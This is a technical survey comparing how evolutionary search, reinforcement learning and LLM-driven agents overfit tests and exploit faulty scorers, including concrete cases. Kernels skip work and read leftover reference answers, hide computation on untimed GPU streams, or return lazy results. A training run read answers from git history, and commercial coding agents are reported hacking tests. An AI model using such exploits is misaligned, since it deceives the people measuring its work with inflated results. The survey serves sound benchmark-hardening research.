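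Here $L$ is the expected loss on fresh cases, $\hat{L}$ is the loss on the $m$ training cases, $s$ is the largest permitted number of nodes in the tree, and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of permitted tree structures. $B$ limits the formula's outputs, $R$ limits its adjustable constants, $G$ is how sharply the outputs respond to those constants, and the $C$s are fixed numbers. The first square root accounts for tuning the constants, the second accounts for choosing a structure, and both grow with the size limit $s$.

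The bound and the experiments are compatible, because the bound depends on the maximum size the designer allows, whatever size evolves, and covers the worst formula within that limit. The bound is also very loose. In Silva's set-up, with four operators, 241 variables and a depth limit of 17, each extra node adds about 8.2 to $\ln|\mathcal{T}|$. With 182 training molecules, and with $B$ and $C_2$ set to 1, the term for choosing a structure exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, at 23 nodes, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond that size. The depth limit hardly helps, because it only reduces the growth in the number of tree shapes from about fourfold per node to 3.89-fold.

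### Why a network can fit noise and still predict well

Deep learning has the same puzzle on a larger scale. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that deep networks are highly complex by traditional measures but generalise well. Even the networks that memorised random labels classified most new images correctly when trained on real labels.

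Researchers traditionally expected test error to fall as a model grows, reach a minimum, and then rise as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a longer curve, which they named double descent. Test error still rises after the first minimum, and it peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit every training case exactly. Then it falls again, sometimes below the first minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern image and translation networks later that year. They also found that adding training data increased test error at some model sizes, because the extra data moved the peak.

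Linear regression shows why in a simple setting. Suppose there are 100 training cases, and the model has to predict the sum of an input $x$ and random noise, each with variance 1. Besides $x$, the model receives junk inputs, which are unrelated random numbers. Each junk input is faint, and their variances add up to 1 however many there are. Each input has one parameter, and training minimises the squared error. When many parameter settings fit the training cases perfectly, the model takes the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

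| Parameters | Average error, training cases | Average error, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.01 |

No model can get below an error of 1 on fresh cases, because the noise is unpredictable. With 98 parameters, the model can barely match the noise in 100 cases, and doing so takes large positive and negative parameters that make its other predictions much worse. With a million parameters, it can fit the noise in each training case by very slightly adjusting the parameters on a huge number of faint inputs. Those adjustments add up to the right amount on that one case and almost cancel out on any other.

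This is benign overfitting, named in a 2020 paper by Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler. They proved that, in linear regression, it requires the directions unimportant for prediction to far outnumber the training cases. Having many parameters isn't enough. If each junk input in the example were as strong as $x$, the million-parameter model would spread the real signal thinly across the junk inputs and predict roughly zero every time, for an error of about 2.

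The table also shows that the sampling gap is a limited measure of harm. The models with one parameter and with a million predict equally well, but the gap is 0.02 for the first and 1.01 for the second. The larger model's training score is no guide to its quality, but the model itself is fine. Similarly, an evolved sorting program that stored the answers to its ten training lists and sorted every other list properly would be wasteful but correct. Memorising is harmful if the learner does badly on the cases it hasn't memorised, and that depends on which of the many perfect fits the method finds.

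### Patches that pass their tests

Smith and colleagues compared automated program repair methods on the same bugs and tests. They collected 778 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a programming course, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The methods searched for patches using the instructor's tests, of which each program had between six and nine. The researchers then checked the patches with a second set of tests, which software had generated to exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg evolved its patches, while TrpAutoRepair tried random single edits. Each made 62,240 repair attempts, using between a quarter and all of the instructor's tests.

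GenProg found a patch that passed all its tests for 59.9% of the faulty programs, and TrpAutoRepair did so for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the second set of tests. On average, GenProg's patches passed 68.7% of that set and TrpAutoRepair's passed 72.1%. The tools located faults in the same way and took their edits from the same stock of code, so they differed mainly in how they searched, which had little effect on overfitting. Students who fixed their own programs overfitted the tests about as much as the tools did.

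The number of tests had a clearer effect, with both tools producing better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests, although the statistical relationships were not strong. Even for a single patch chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence allows the pass rate on seven tests to exceed the true pass rate by up to 0.46. Trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, which fits the finding that bloat is a separate problem.

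Part of the shortfall arose because the two sets of tests came from different processes, not because of sampling. When Smith and colleagues swapped the sets' roles, patches built on the software's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the software's. Two similar-sized samples of the same kind of case should have been roughly interchangeable. The instructor had divided the possible inputs into types and tested each type, which probably covered the assignment better than the software's method of following the branches of one solution.

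*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked patches for much larger programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. The patches came from GenProg, which earlier work had credited with fixing 55 of 105 defects; RSRepair, which is TrpAutoRepair under another name; and AE, which searches without randomness.

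| System | Patches checked | Gave correct outputs on all test inputs | Of these, only removed functionality | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered two of the 105 defects. The 304 patches that failed on their own test inputs were accepted because of faulty scoring, mostly by scripts that checked whether a program had exited normally and ignored its output. The other 105 incorrect patches gave the right output on every test input. Typically, only the test that exposed the fault used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass and broke no others. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Like the program that reverses descending lists, such a patch would pass any number of new tests with the same gap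 in coverage.

All three systems failed in the same way, which again suggests that the search method was not the main cause. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Kali did at least as well without evolution because deleting functionality was the most common way to pass the tests.

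Better tests eliminated bad patches but did not produce good ones. Qi and colleagues fixed the scoring, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those too, it found none. GenProg can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, and its search space contained a correct patch for only three of 20 defects that a later system could in principle fix. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 bugs in Java programs, adding automatically generated tests changed the patches but was not effective at making incorrect ones correct. Lo and Le Goues also found several forms of overfitting in methods that derive patches by logical analysis instead of trial and error.

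Language models write better candidate patches. Some still pass the tests while being wrong, but a far smaller share than GenProg's 105 out of 110. In SWE-bench, the usual benchmark, a model tries to resolve real issues from open-source projects, and its patches are run against the projects' tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu retested patches that had passed and found that 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite. They also found that weak tests had inflated success rates by about six percentage points. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and identified 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly accepted.

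The difference is probably due less to the tests than to the patches each method proposes. Suppose a test suite passes every correct patch and one in 50 wrong ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, only about 5% of the patches that pass will be correct. If one in three is correct, about 96% will be. The comparison between GenProg and language models isn't controlled, because the benchmarks differ, and GenProg searched against the same tests that approved its patches, whereas models on SWE-bench normally don't see the deciding tests. But a method can change the rate of overfitting by changing the share of its candidates that are correct, without searching more or less greedily.

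### Research agents and the number of attempts

Research agents, which use language models to design and train machine-learning systems, also select solutions by score. On MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions, an agent writes many candidate solutions, scores them on validation data, and submits one. The submission's score on separate test data determines whether it wins a medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) compares greedy search, which keeps improving the best solution so far, with tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising ones, and with evolutionary search. Choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search.

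That is a substantial loss, given that the paper's best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts on the smaller version of the benchmark. Better selection could recover at most this much, because a solution chosen for its test score owes part of that score to luck on the test data. All three searches had the problem, as expected if it comes from choosing the top scorer among many candidates.

A fair comparison of methods therefore has to control how many candidates each gets. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with the same language model. Each system had 40 independent runs of 200 steps per task, or 8,000 candidate programs. Published comparisons often use only one run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last on a single run but first on the best of 40,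 while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Anyone comparing the systems at only one budget could have mistaken an effect of the number of attempts for an effect of the method.

One task in these experiments shows that extra attempts can turn up an exploit, although the experiments don't measure a gap between validation and test scores. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, to finish as quickly as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the best score of either rival. It scheduled only one transaction from each batch, and the scorer didn't check for the missing 297. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of getting the exploit with one run and about a 15% chance with three, but with all 40 it was certain to appear and have the highest score.

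The scorer also drew a random workload at each evaluation, so a program could score well just because its workload was easy. Oved and colleagues reduced that error by evaluating each run's best program again, but repeating the evaluation can't reveal the missing transactions.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), compared evolution with best-of-n, in which the model writes every program from scratch. Evolution's prompts include earlier programs, so each candidate requires processing about six times as much text. With equal amounts of text and the known exploits removed, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. In the other three, all on a geometry problem where improving an existing solution keeps yielding gains, it was 23% to 28%. AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage over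 best-of-n at scheduling fell to 2% after the correction.

Evolution's advantage also depends on the language model. With the original model, evolution led by an average of 7% across all five tasks, while with a different model it led by an average of 30% on three of them. So the method does affect how high the scores go, but the size of the effect varies with the task and the model.

The two mathematical tasks, the geometry problem and packing circles into a square, work as a control. Each has a single case, and its scorer checks the whole answer, so there is no sample to overfit, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits in any of the 240 runs. A higher score on these tasks meant a better solution, however many candidates the search had tried.

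## Scoring well through a flaw in the scorer

A fault in a scorer's code can cause the same error on every test case, so adding cases doesn't help. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have both produced programs that exploit such faults, and some of the exploits are similar enough to compare step by step.

### Answers within reach

Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve repairs for a faulty program. The scorer ran each candidate and compared its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. With the files missing, the scorer gave full marks to that program and to the rest of the population. Good and bad programs now scored the same, so selection could no longer favor the better ones. Genetic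 programming varies code at random, and a single random change was enough to cause the deletion.

A reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside benefited from a similar oversight. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that the run's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The task environments contained the projects' unpruned git history, a record of code changes that can include the developers' own solution.

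Both scorers kept their answers where a candidate could reach them, so moving the answers would have prevented both exploits. Deleting the files raised every candidate's score, which stopped the search from making progress. But reading the history raised only the scores of outputs that used it, so further training could make such outputs more common.

### Games and simulators

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a well-known example from reinforcement learning. In the game Coast Runners, the intended goal was to finish a boat race quickly, but the agent also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

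DeepMind (2020) explains this as a fault in reward shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based. In the simplest version, every position $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the track, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Going backwards then loses as much as going forwards earns, so a full circle earns nothing. The green blocks, however, gave a reward on every lap. Suppose the whole course has 30 blocks worth a point each, finishing earns nothing extra, and a small circle has three blocks that return every ten seconds. An agent that circles for more than 100 seconds then scores higher than one that finishes the course. Circling was the best policy under the reward the agent had, so the learning algorithm had worked correctly.

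Evolution strategies produced very similar behaviour in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a network with about 1.7 million parameters. In each round, 798 noisy copies played the game, and the method moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. One resulting agent collected some points, then stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close before jumping off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent did this repeatedly.

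The published accounts differ on why this could continue. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the lost life, which would make it a bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so it is hard to tell which account is right. If the first is, the case is very similar to the boat race, because both games worked as designed and gave points for something other than finishing.

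Another Q\*bert agent did find a bug. After it completed the first level in a particular way, the platforms blinked, the game failed to advance, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000. The exploit worked in only eight of the network's 30 test games, so someone who watched three games would have had about a 39% chance of missing it. Those eight games raised the network's average to 263,242, while the other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

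In 1997, an evolved braking system for aircraft exploited an overflow bug in its simulator. Robert Feldt wanted software that would stop planes smoothly on an aircraft carrier, and the simulator gave better scores for lower forces on the plane, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, although Feldt had expected the search to take many generations. The evolved programs applied forces too large for the computer to store. Such numbers roll over to zero, as 65,536 does in a counter that stops at 65,535, so the most violent landings got the best scores.

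These cases don't show that evolution strategies are especially prone to finding bugs in games. Reinforcement learning on Atari games sometimes clips rewards, so that a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left rewards unclipped and observed that this drew their agents towards high-reward behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. Two methods may exploit different flaws because of a convention such as clipping rather than because of how they learn.

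### New exploits after a fix

Fixing a scorer often exposes another fault. Peter Krcah, a contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far from the ground its initially lowest block got. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping. They had evolved into long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

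*Kevin* (2025) reports a similar sequence in reinforcement learning. The project trained language models to write fast code for graphics chips to replace existing library code. An early, small model often copied the library code, which guaranteed the right output. The researchers switched to a more capable model, which wrote new code for simple operations but used the library for those that needed the most computation. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

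Lehman argued in 2019 that safety problems like these arise in evolutionary computation as much as in the rest of machine learning. Research benchmarks leave out many real-world complications, so they tend to hide these problems. One proposal was to adopt safety tools from statistical machine learning. That is reasonable at least for the scorer, because the exploits are similar and the scorer usually doesn't depend on the learning method.

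### GPU kernels

The closest match between the two approaches comes from code for graphics chips (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, supplies a reference solution for each task, written with the PyTorch library. A new kernel must match the output of the reference and is scored by how many times faster it runs.

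In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models propose kernels and evolutionary search builds on the fastest. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outsiders could not verify. It later apologized, saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The article also mentions kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run.

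Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes what is probably the same flaw. The evaluation runs the reference solution, which leaves the right answer in memory, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from the same place. A kernel that does nothing leaves that answer there, so it passes the check in almost no time. Extra test inputs would not reveal this, because the reference leaves the right answer in memory for each one.

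*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on KernelBench with reinforcement learning, using speed as the reward. GPUs can process several queues of work, called streams, but KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of 250 kernels, the model exploited this by moving work to other streams, which produced an entirely artificial overall speedup of 18 times. GenProg had once got round its scorer's limit on processor time in much the same way, by producing programs that slept forever and so used none.

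Li and colleagues list further exploits. Some kernels shrank the task, for example by processing fewer inputs at once. Some returned an object that computed the answer only when the checker read it, after the timer had stopped. Others stored their results and returned an old one when a new input had the same memory address as an earlier one. The old result should have been wrong, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass.

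So the two headline results came from different flaws, one in the correctness check and the other in the timer, but both approaches also benefited from the same badly designed tasks. One task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row, but the reference solution also multiplies by all the zeros. With 1,000 rows, it does 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary.

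Sakana AI's researchers found a kernel that was 51 times faster than the reference on this task. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the task as compromised because the reference is so inefficient. Li and colleagues present a 64-fold speedup on the same task as a success. Both kernels are correct for every input, so whether they count as reward hacking depends on the intended goal. The speedups are real but are poor evidence of skill at programming GPUs.

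A less ambiguous task has softmax among its last steps. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, but here the list has only one number, so the result is always 1. The evolved kernel hard-coded a 1 and ran 124 times faster than the reference. When Lange and colleagues removed more than 80 suspect tasks out of 200, their average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Hacking probably doesn't account for the whole drop, since the filter also removed tasks where a kernel might have been faster for legitimate reasons. Stanford Scaling Intelligence kept some tasks that a similar filter had rejected, because those tasks resembled real use. The final average speedup that Li and colleagues report, 3.12, covers all 250 tasks.

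The timer exploit also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a system in which several agents propose kernels in rounds and can build on valid kernels from earlier rounds. This is closer to evolutionary search than to reinforcement learning. The paper reports that agents optimising kernels hid work on untimed streams, stored answers, and returned objects that computed nothing until the check.

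One of these exploits could easily have started as a mistake that a human programmer could also make, and the scorer would reward it whether or not it was deliberate. The kernel used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. The first pass did the computation and filled in the right output, but the code didn't specify which stream the kernel should use, so the timed replays contained no work.

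| Flaw in the scorer or task | Exploit | Reported in search | Reported in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check reads memory holding the reference answer | Do nothing | AI CUDA Engineer (probably) | |
| Timer covers one stream | Work on another | *SOL-ExecBench* | Li and colleagues |
| Check accepts unfinished output | Compute only during the check | *SOL-ExecBench* | Li and colleagues |
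| Repeated runs reuse memory addresses | Return a stored answer | *SOL-ExecBench* | Li and colleagues |
| Reference does needless work | Skip that work | Lange and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Score ignores whether new code did the work | Call the library | | *Kevin* |

The projects used different evaluation code and looked for different faults, so an empty cell doesn't mean the method is immune. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six more exploits from reinforcement learning, all of which leave the real computation to existing code. In one, the new kernel runs but the program ignores its result.

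The overlap in the table is good evidence that the scorer matters more than the update rule, but the comparison isn't clean. Language models wrote the candidates on both sides, and they may have picked up similar tricks from similar training data. The system built by Li and colleagues also resembles evolutionary search in part, because its prompts contain two earlier kernels with their speeds, drawn from a database that favours fast ones. The older programs that deleted files or slept forever are useful additional evidence because genetic programming produced them without any language model.

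Comparing a kernel's measured speed with the chip's maximum speed can catch several of these exploits, even if nobody knows how they work. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes $2 \times 4096^3$, or about 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, the kernel or the measurement is wrong. The check misses any fake speedup that stays within the chip's limit.

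### AlphaEvolve and the gaps between grid points

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. These faults included relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models, and checking only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

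As an example of the second kind of fault, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at all eleven points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them and is negative half the time. Doubling the number of intervals would catch this function, but $\cos(40\pi x)$ would pass the new check.

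A sound check also needs a bound on how quickly the function can change. Suppose the slope's magnitude never exceeds $L$. If the grid points are $h$ apart, every point is within $h/2$ of one of them, and the function can fall by at most $Lh/2$ over that distance. It is therefore never negative if its value is at least $Lh/2$ at every grid point. The slope of $\cos(20\pi x)$ reaches about 63, so with $h = 0.1$ its grid values would have to be at least 3.1 to pass, but they are only 1.

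This fault is hard to classify as either a bad scorer or too few test cases, because the grid points are in effect test cases. Ten random points would miss the fault in $\cos(20\pi x)$ only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if a function is negative only on a very narrow interval, random points would usually miss that interval, and a single negative value makes the solution invalid. Consistent with this, Oved and colleagues found no exploits on their two mathematical tasks, where the scorers checked the whole answer.

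Georgiev and colleagues also wanted programs that solve a problem at any size $n$, so they scored each program over a range of sizes. The programs generalised better when the language model saw earlier solutions only for small $n$, and the researchers suggest that having fewer examples encourages more fundamental ideas. AlphaEvolve had fewer examples to imitate, but its programs were still tested on the larger sizes, where a program that fits a few small solutions by some special trick would score badly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding by Smith and colleagues that repair tools wrote better patches when they had more tests. Georgiev and colleagues drew their lesson from practical work on several problems, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

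### How often it happens

Published rates of reward hacking vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three frontier models in five agent set-ups. The agents improved code step by step using public tests, and the researchers then tried the code on separate tasks hidden from the agents. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

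The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its definition also covers ordinary overfitting, such as code that happens to suit the public tests without exploiting any flaw. The rates are therefore better evidence of how far to trust a public score than of how often agents exploit a scorer.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%) hid work from the timer, but that figure leaves out their model's other exploits. It also matters whether exploits are counted per attempt or per search, because an exploit that is rare in single attempts can still win a search that makes many, as in AdaEvolve's scheduling runs.

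Commercial coding agents, which people use without training them further, also exploit tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Unlike an evolved sorting program, such an agent may be able to detect that its solution isn't what the user wanted.

The individual cases show that programs can exploit faulty scorers under genetic programming, evolution strategies, reinforcement learning and search guided by language models, but not which method produces such exploits most often. The collection by Lehman and colleagues, for example, doesn't count the projects in which evolution did what its designers wanted. Large exploits are also easier to notice than small ones. Poolside investigated a sudden jump of 20%, and outsiders tested Sakana AI's kernels after the company had announced speedups of up to 100 times. An exploit that raised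 a score by 2% could have been mistaken for ordinary progress under any of these methods.

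## How each method finds a flaw and reinforces it

An exploit changes the outcome of training only if the learning method produces it at least once and then makes it more common. Two methods with the same faulty scorer can differ on either point.

In best-of-n, an exploit only has to appear once. If each output has a 1% chance of containing it, a batch of 100 includes at least one about 63% of the time. The next batch has the same chance, whereas the other methods can make the exploit more common.

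### Genetic programming

Whether genetic programming can reach an exploit depends on its instructions and on how many edits separate the exploit from existing programs. If the instructions include an empty list, a single mutation can replace a whole sorting program with that instruction. Suppose another exploit takes one particular edit, which mutation makes in one child in 10,000. A run with 500 programs and 100 generations produces 50,000 children, so it has a 99% chance of finding the exploit. If the exploit takes two such edits in the same child, the chance drops to about 0.05%. The odds are much better if the first edit doesn't lower the score, because the edited program can then survive until a later mutation adds the second. Crossover can also combine edits from two parents.

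Once an exploit appears, it can spread very quickly. A common way to choose parents is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and picks the highest scorer. Suppose 1% of the population has an exploit that outscores everything else, each tournament has seven entrants, and children are exact copies of their parents. As Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, point out, a program without the exploit can win only if all seven entrants lack it. The chance of that is $0.99^7$, or 93.2%. With a starting share $P_0$ and tournaments of size $s$, the exploit's share after $t$ generations is

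$$P_t = 1-(1-P_0)^{s^t}.$$

This gives 6.8% after one generation, 38.9% after two and 96.8% after three. By a related formula, a single copy in a population of 500 takes over in about four generations, or about 12 if tournaments have only two entrants.

A tournament only compares ranks, so an exploit that beats the best legitimate program by one point spreads as fast as one that beats it by a million. Under an older scheme, proportionate selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. An exploit with 100 times everyone else's score would go from 1% of the population to about 50% in one generation, but one with a 1% advantage would take about 460 generations to get there.

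Mutation and crossover break some of the copies. Goldberg and Deb account for this by multiplying the growth from selection by the proportion of copies that survive intact. Tournaments of seven multiply a rare exploit almost sevenfold, so even a fairly fragile one can keep spreading and become common, as long as more than about one child in seven inherits it in working order.

### Policy gradient

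Suppose a model either uses an exploit, with probability $p$ and reward $r_E$, or makes an honest attempt, with reward $r_H$. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_E + (1-p)\,r_H$. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_E - r_H).$$

Each update adds this gradient, times a learning rate, to $z$. More generally, for any number of actions, each action's gradient is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*).

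The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the exploit has a probability of 50%, but only 0.0099 at 1%, so a rare exploit grows slowly at first. Training also has to estimate the gradient from sampled outputs, and an exploit that never appears among them gets no direct reinforcement. With a learning rate and a reward difference of 1, policy gradient compares with tournaments as follows:

| Exploit's starting share | Generations to pass 50%, tournaments of seven | Updates to pass 50%, policy gradient |
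|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 14 |
| 1% | 3 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 4 | about 1,000 |

A generation and an update take different amounts of work, and a lower learning rate would increase the numbers in the last column. But when the exploit is ten times rarer, genetic programming needs only one or two more generations, while policy gradient needs roughly ten times as many updates.

Methods used on language models narrow this difference. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes one of them, GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses in its group. The standard version divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When exploits are rare, rewards vary little, so the division enlarges the update. With very large groups, the gradient in the example becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the exploit goes from 1% to 50% of responses in about 20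 updates instead of 110. As in a tournament, it no longer matters how much more reward the exploit earns. However, a group still can't reinforce an exploit it doesn't contain. If 0.1% of responses contain the exploit, a group of 16 includes at least one of them 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time.

How strongly training favours an exploit also depends on what the alternatives earn. If honest attempts already earn full reward, the exploit has no advantage. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, training was close to the optimum after 100 updates. With those probabilities swapped, training first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Their example isn't about reward hacking, but the best action could be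 an exploit and the second-best an honest solution. A designer who watched only the first few thousand updates would then see a model learning to do the task properly.

Real training runs are harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with loopholes, and recorded when at least half of a model's outputs first exploited them. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Models reached it sooner when more outputs were sampled per task, possibly because larger samples are more likely to include a rare exploit. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard also made hacking worse.

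Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how often a model gives correct, hacking and other outputs on each task. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict runs of a larger one. Its typical error in predicting the median onset was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. Unlike the two-action formula, the simulator lets results on one task affect behaviour on others. Because a network uses the same parameters for every task, an exploit that training reinforces on one task can become common on another where it had never appeared.

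### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies score $N$ noisy copies of the model in each round, where copy $i$ has noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ added to its parameters $\theta$. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used on language models, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations copy $i$ scored above the average. On average, such updates climb a smoothed version of the score $f$:

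$$f_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)].$$

This is the average score of models scattered around $\theta$. The average has a slope to follow even when the reward is all-or-nothing, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

Smoothing favours solutions whose neighbours also score well. Suppose an exploit scores 10 if the noise in each of ten particular parameters is within one standard deviation of zero, and 0 otherwise. About 68% of noise values are that small, so the exploit works in $0.68^{10}$, or about 2%, of noisy copies, and its average score is about 0.2. A legitimate solution that scores 1 and works in 90% of copies averages 0.9, so it ranks higher. The unsmoothed score, which ordinary gradient ascent climbs, ranks the exploit higher.

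*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this effect on simple two-parameter problems. In one, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. Gradient ascent followed the path to the end, but evolution strategies with large noise stopped partway because too many copies landed off the path. In another, high scores surround a small hole where the score is zero. With large noise, the method settled in the middle of the hole because most of its copies landed in the high-scoring area around it. A high average score across the copies therefore doesn't guarantee a high score for the model at their centre.

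They also compared controllers for a simulated walking robot, each a network with about 167,000 parameters. Evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and a policy gradient method had produced controllers that walked about equally well. When the researchers added noise to the parameters, the controllers from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance. The test favored these controllers because they had been trained with noise of the same size. The researchers left open whether robustness to parameter noise brings any other kind of robustness.

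Qiu and colleagues give this smoothing as the main reason evolution strategies hacked rewards less in their experiments. That explanation only works if exploits are more fragile than honest solutions, and a commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* doubts that they are. If the exploit in the example above also worked in 90% of copies, it would average 9 and easily beat the honest solution. Some exploits probably are that robust, because a model that always returns an empty list has fewer ways to fail than one that has to put every number in the right place.

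Evolution strategies are closer to gradient ascent than to genetic programming, despite their name. They keep a single model and discard the noisy copies after each round, so an exploit found in one copy doesn't carry over intact. If one of 30 copies finds an exploit and the rest tie, its normalised score is 5.4, however large its lead. With the noise and learning rate that Qiu and colleagues used on an arithmetic puzzle, the update moves the model about 9% of the way towards that copy. Genetic programming with 30 programs and tournaments of seven would make about six full copies of the program that found the exploit.

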